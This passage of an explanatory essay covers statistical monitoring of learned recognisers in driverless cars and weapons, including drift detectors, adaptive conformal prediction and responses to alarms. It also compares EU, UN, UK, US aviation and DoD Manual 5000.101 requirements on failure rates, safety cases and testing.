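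The owner can bet that p-values will be small after a change by starting a score at 1 and multiplying it by 1.5 − p after each observation. Without a change, the average multiplier is 1, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms, as *WATCH* (2025) explains. If the new inputs have p-values around 0.05, the score passes 100 after 13 observations. The bets must use only the p-values, because *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale that used the full data could never grow under this hypothesis.

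*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using such scores to decide when to retrain. On wine-quality data, the scores grew fastest for the neural network whose accuracy had fallen most. But Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the alarm depends heavily on how the method measures strangeness and can go off when accuracy has not changed. An alarm therefore does not bound the failure rate.

Adaptive conformal prediction, by contrast, neither tests for a change nor bounds the recogniser's own failure rate. It adjusts the set of possible answers that conformal prediction returns. Let a be the permitted miss rate, aₜ the setting used for demand t, and eₜ equal 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. After learning the answer, the method sets

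aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(a − eₜ),

where g is a small step size. A miss lowers the setting, which makes the next sets larger, and each success makes them slightly smaller. Adding up the changes over T demands gives

average miss rate − a = (a₁ − a_(T+1)) / (gT).

The setting can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the set contains every answer and never misses, and at 1 it is empty and always misses. The gap between the average miss rate and the target therefore shrinks roughly as 1/(gT) over T demands, however the operating distribution changes. With g = 0.01, the average is within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 demands.

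That average gives no protection in any particular dangerous situation. If 50 of the 10,000 encounters involve ambulances, the sets could miss the right answer for all 50 and the overall miss rate could still be 0.5%, within a 1% target. The method also reacts only after a miss has happened and somebody has supplied the true answer.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Owners who lack the true answers for field data can check how much the inputs differ from the training data. *SafeML*, an early proposal from 2020, estimates a classifier's accuracy from statistical distances between training and field data. One experiment used artificial data in which the class depends on a combination of two inputs. For four classifiers that handled this well, estimates from five of the distance measures were within nine percentage points of the lowest true accuracy. The fifth classifier could draw only straight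 boundaries, and its lowest accuracy was 51%, little better than guessing. The same five measures estimated its accuracy at 76% to 99%, so the method gave false reassurance about the worst classifier.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to predict which inputs the first will get wrong. An alarm goes off when the share of predicted errors rises too far. The limit on false alarms holds only if the second model does not wrongly predict errors more often in service than before, which nobody can check without the correct answers.

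Researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data for individual American states and tested them on other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the shifts it missed may have been minor, because the researchers counted any rise in the error rate as harmful.

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector of unfamiliar images with the network's accuracy on familiar and shifted images. It compares up to six detectors on each of five datasets. A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shifted images it flags and the share of familiar images it passes, so 50% is no better than chance.

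| Dataset | Network accuracy, familiar images | Network accuracy, shifted images | Balanced accuracy, best detector | Balanced accuracy, worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (CCT) | 91% | 31% | 89% | 53% |
| Objects in varied settings (NICO++) | 94% | 24–27% | 90% | 52% |
| Office objects, different cameras (Office31) | 39% | 5% | 89% | 57% |
| Household objects, different styles (OfficeHome) | 40% | 11–30% | 61% | 51% |
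| Polyps in colonoscopy images | 87% | 33–74% | 75% | 55% |

No detector was best everywhere. The one that scored 89% on office objects scored only 52% on household objects. If a detector with 61% balanced accuracy made both kinds of error equally often, it would miss 39% of shifted images and flag 39% of familiar ones.

The method first corrects the share of flagged images for the detector's known errors, using the same equation that earlier gave the share of military vehicles. Suppose a detector flags 89% of shifted images and 11% of familiar ones. If it flags 26.6% of all images in service, then about 20% of all images are shifted. In the wildlife example, the network was 91% accurate on familiar images and 31% accurate on shifted ones, so its estimated accuracy in service is 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 31%, or 79%.

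The estimates were typically within one to ten percentage points of the true accuracy. They were often at least ten times closer than assuming the accuracy measured on familiar images when shifts were common, but usually no better when shifts were rare. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs shifted examples that resemble those that occur in service, which an owner will not have for a new decoy.

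When hazards are rare, false alarms make it hard to see a change in how often the detector flags images. If one image in 1,000 is shifted, the detector in the example flags 11.08% of images, compared with 11% when none are shifted. The owner would need more than 600,000 independent images before that difference exceeded twice its standard error. Even an estimate accurate to within one percentage point is too coarse to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, because the error could be 100 times the permitted failure rate.

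A detector that flags unfamiliar images does not directly detect the recogniser's errors. A new camera may change every image without affecting the recogniser's answers, and the detector would then flag thousands of harmless images. Under concept shift, the right answers change but the images do not, so the detector would miss the resulting errors. Decoys are made to look like familiar targets, so the better the decoy, the less likely the detector is to flag it.

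### Responses to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the owner can act on it in time. One option is to narrow the operational design domain. In the earlier invented example, a recogniser made about 32 errors in 10,000 encounters in a region where 30% of encounters were at night. Banning its use at night would reduce the rate to about 3.6 in 10,000. To do this, the owner must know which condition causes the errors, and an input monitor may show only that something has changed.

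The owner can also pass doubtful cases to a person. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues extend SafeML to do this for traffic signs. Their system collects a batch of images, 15 in the experiment, and compares it with the training data. If confidence is slightly too low, the system gathers more data, and if it is far too low, the driver or a remote operator decides. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be unusable when time is short.

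Human review can be worthwhile even with an imperfect detector. In a cost example based on the polyp images, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that once about 40% of images were shifted, using the network without a detector cost more than always involving a doctor. When the detector sent doubtful images to a doctor, that threshold rose to about 90%. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the doctor has time to look again.

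A car can stop itself for safety without waiting for a person, but stopping can create a new danger, as it did when a Waymo stopped on US 101. Withdrawing the whole fleet prevents further failures but also removes its benefits. If robotaxis crash less often than the people who would drive instead, an unnecessary withdrawal causes injuries. During any withdrawal, the owner also can't collect evidence from cars in service, so it must find another way to show that a repair has worked.

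Most of these options are unavailable once a weapon is in flight. A missile cannot stop in the air, and withdrawing the system or narrowing its design domain affects only weapons not yet launched. A human decision needs a working radio link, which jamming can cut. Even with a link, the operator may have little time to decide, because a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers the last 500 metres in 12 seconds.

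Some weapons may be able to circle, break off or fly to an empty area, if they were designed to and have enough fuel left. But breaking off can also lead to deaths, if an interceptor abandons an incoming missile. Developers therefore have to choose the response before launch. If they program an attack drone to break off whenever an image looks unfamiliar, an opponent can protect real tanks by making them look unfamiliar.

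## What regulators and the military ask for

Before a driverless car or a weapon goes into service, its maker usually has to give an official the evidence that the rules require. Most of these rules call for either a process, such as audits or tests on withheld data, or a safety case, but don't set a failure rate or a confidence level.

### The figure in Europe's car rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force, sets the rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. It requires vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning their overall risk must not exceed that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art.

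A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the American average of 1.09 in the RAND report. At 50 miles per hour, it is 0.2. The limit is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it.

The footnote includes no confidence level. At 95% confidence, the rule of three would require 30 million hours without a death. EU law limits most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles running day and night would take about 2.3 years to accumulate those hours. But the proposed limit on deaths is for market introduction, before a fleet has driven that long, so the manufacturer has to argue from design evidence, simulation and track tests. Authorities check the argument by auditing the company's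 safety management, testing the vehicle in selected scenarios and assessing whether the simulations are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report on safety in service.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 to allow unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves. The regulation requires these cars to avoid all collisions with anything in or crossing their path. One test places a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If these were eight random, independent encounters, eight successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of 31%. The test is a useful check on eight known hazards, but it can't show that the car avoids all collisions.

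### The new United Nations rules

In June, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted common international regulations that require audited safety management and credible test environments (UN News, 2026). The regulations are close to taking effect.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also covers countries that don't use this approval system, such as the United States. It has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own rules, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

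In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Neither draft relies mainly on numerical limits. China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the global draft but more detailed.

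The UN regulation requires at least the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply this concept, without favouring any one approach. Two companies could then comply using different benchmarks, which suits different designs but makes their safety claims hard to compare. The guidance would not resolve this difficulty, because GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes it as explanation and examples that add no new obligations.

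### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles are still in draft. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten, including obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final statement of the principles is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

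The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. It argued that British trials are too small to produce significant results, that local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and that crash results arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

RAND's calculation supports the first argument. If self-driving cars have an injury rate 20% lower than that of American drivers, it would take about 161 million miles of driving to show that they are safer. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would need nearly 15 years. The argument about timing is weaker for the annual report on the performance of authorised cars, which the Act also requires. If the fleet grows large enough, the government could use a numerical limit in that report without having to apply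 it at authorisation.

Officials will assess how self-driving vehicles behave. The government reasons that if the vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because good behaviour on a test drive is weaker evidence for a network than for a person. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can reasonably expect the learner to stop for another in unusual clothes, but a network may not generalise in the same way.

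The draft also requires any human comparison to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This would make the benchmark stricter than the national average, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. For assessing lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines the benchmark driver more concretely as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor can compare a car's behaviour with that standard, but it doesn't provide a crash rate either.

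### Crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, instead of seeking government approval as they would in Europe. The federal rule specific to driverless cars requires companies to report crashes but sets no maximum crash rate.

In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of this reporting scheme for three years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. The changes would save operators work, but if they remove many minor crashes from the record, analysts will lose some of the frequent events that can reveal a problem early. Such events revealed a problem with Cruise after only 727,000 miles. NHTSA (2026) also invited comments on the draft global regulation to inform the American position, including any link to future domestic rules.

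### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two industry standards provide much of the vocabulary for these rules. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. The EU regulation makes the same distinction, and its definition of operational safety includes false and missed detections. Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses acceptance criteria and derives validation targets from them, but the standard sets no universal failure rate.

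UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that the safety case for an autonomous product must address, including machine learning, maintenance and feedback from products in service. It does not prescribe a test or pass mark, so a company can comply with it and still need to persuade a regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Learned components in aircraft

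In aviation, the severity of a possible software failure determines the software's assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours does not apply directly to software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this approach to machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them adds "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Developers also have to define the model's operating conditions, measure its performance and use the results in the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI for comment.

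Measured performance can therefore support a numerical target for the whole system, even when the network does not have to meet that target alone, as in Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft. Suppose a learned landing aid gives a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one in every 100,000 such instructions. If the two fail independently, a dangerous instruction gets through once in a billion hours. To support those figures at 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 failure-free hours for the landing aid and 300,000 failure-free demands for the monitor. That much testing is practical, unlike the three billion hours needed to test the combined system directly. This reduction in testing depends on independence, which is hard to establish if both components use the same camera.

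### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of American military systems that use AI. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual requires measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but leaves the required values to each programme. It sets no general failure rate or confidence level.

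Its strongest protection is an independent test dataset that testers never show to developers. Developers fit the model with training data, tune it with validation data, and share a further test set with the testers. The independent set must have no examples in common with those three, must represent operations, and must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

An independent test set guards against a network that has memorised its test cases, but it does not by itself give an error rate for the field. Suppose the set contains 800 familiar images with 8 errors and 200 unfamiliar ones with 60 errors. The overall error rate is 6.8%. If only 1% of images in the field are unfamiliar, the expected rate is 1.3%, but if half are, it is 15.5%. Testers need to report the two groups separately and estimate their shares in the field.

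Testing has to continue after the system enters service. Each programme must have a monitoring plan, and its manager must state in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift in time, and they must support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion does not ban these systems, and the Pentagon's general testing rules presumably still apply to them. Vision-language models used as recognisers would probably count as generative AI, so the manual's more specific procedures would not cover them.

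Two Pentagon guidebooks from February 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, recommend methods for developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being developed. Unlike the manual, they are not binding.

Test plans for autonomous weapons must also satisfy Directive 3000.09, which the manual cites in its January 2023 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive is meant to minimise failures that could cause unintended attacks, but it doesn't define a tolerable failure rate.

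### The European regulation and the manual compared

| | EU regulation on driverless vehicles | DoD Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative conditions | The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and the assessment uses normal, critical and failure scenarios within it | Testers use withheld data based on existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios, with new examples added |
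| Software updates | The manufacturer needs a compliant update process, and the car records its software version with each logged event | The programme must track model versions, plan repeat tests and set triggers for testing after fielding |
| Changed threat | The manufacturer must manage new traffic scenarios throughout the vehicle's life and protect the system from unauthorised access | Testers must re-evaluate selected measures as threats change, and live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive or poison the AI |

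The European regulation gives the manufacturer more control over what counts as representative, because the manufacturer sets the limits of the design domain. The car must recognise conditions such as rain, fog and darkness and stop safely if it reaches those limits. This protects against leaving the domain, but not against every change inside it, such as a city filling with electric scooters while the weather and types of road stay the same. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the training data and the operational environment, which could reveal such a change if testers have recent field data.

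Both texts deal with software updates mainly through procedures. Europe's requirement to record the software version lets analysts separate events by version, but they would also need each version's mileage to calculate rates. In the American system, testers can run a new version on data that its developers have not seen, as long as nobody has told the developers which cases an earlier version failed. The manual suggests that the withheld dataset may grow over time, but adding new cases does not make those already revealed independent again.

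Regulators disagree more about how often to repeat the approval than about whether to control updates. A Dutch paper for a UN session on AI in late October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a system that avoids re-approving every model update and is aligned with ISO 21448 and other standards. Repeating the full approval each time could delay an urgent repair. But retraining can have side effects, so an audit of the update process cannot replace fresh tests of the new model.

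The manual addresses a changing opponent more fully. It requires live-fire tests to include evasion, the deliberate deception of an AI system, which covers adversarial patches. The European rule on unauthorised access does not apply to a patch on a stop sign, because a vandal can attach one without access to the car's software. Altering the sign might count as foreseeable misuse by another road user, which the definition of operational safety covers. The manual's tests include only the attacks that testers think of and can carry out. If an enemy changes its decoys every few weeks, the results will be useful only if testers test the new decoys as quickly as they appear.

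### Numerical limits or structured arguments

A numerical limit is useful because a system can clearly fail it, whereas a company that has promised only "acceptable" safety can argue after each failure that its system still qualifies. With a number, regulators can compare manufacturers and set an alarm in advance. The sequential tests used to monitor a recogniser also need a numerical limit.

An error limit is easy to meet if it measures the wrong thing. Patriot could have met a strict limit on errors per observation in 2003 despite shooting down two friendly aircraft. The accident-prevention charity RoSPA similarly objects that an overall comparison with human performance can mask important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Separate limits for each condition would help, though each would need its own tests.

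A strict limit can also produce false precision. If a regulator demands proof of at most one death in ten million hours before a fleet exists, the manufacturer can show this only by adding assumptions about the simulator, the design or its prior confidence. The number may look like a measurement even though little of it comes from observed driving.

In a safety case, a developer can state those assumptions explicitly and combine evidence that can't be expressed in a common unit. For example, the developer can explain how a car detects a stopped school bus, what happens if the camera fails, and who reviews the resulting incidents. The safety case can also address a severe hazard that is too rare to affect the crash rate. Officials can examine all of this before the car carries any passengers.

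The main danger is that the people who write a safety case already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and had missed a serious fire hazard. A safety case for learned perception can also be long and still fail to close the gap that Salay and colleagues found between evidence about a component and claims about the whole vehicle.

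The two approaches work better together. A safety case could set a limit, such as one stopped school bus wrongly passed in 1,000, present the test results that support it, and state how many later violations would suspend the claim. The argument would explain why the limit matters and what other protections exist, and critics could use the count of violations to show that the claim is wrong. The flexible UN approach allows this, but requiring such limits would make safety cases easier to challenge.

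Independent reviewers matter especially for weapons, because outsiders rarely see the requirements or test results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which issued Manual 5000.101, reduced by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said the cut would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own operational tests. But the manual lets the office approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, and the office now has fewer people to judge whether an exception is justified.
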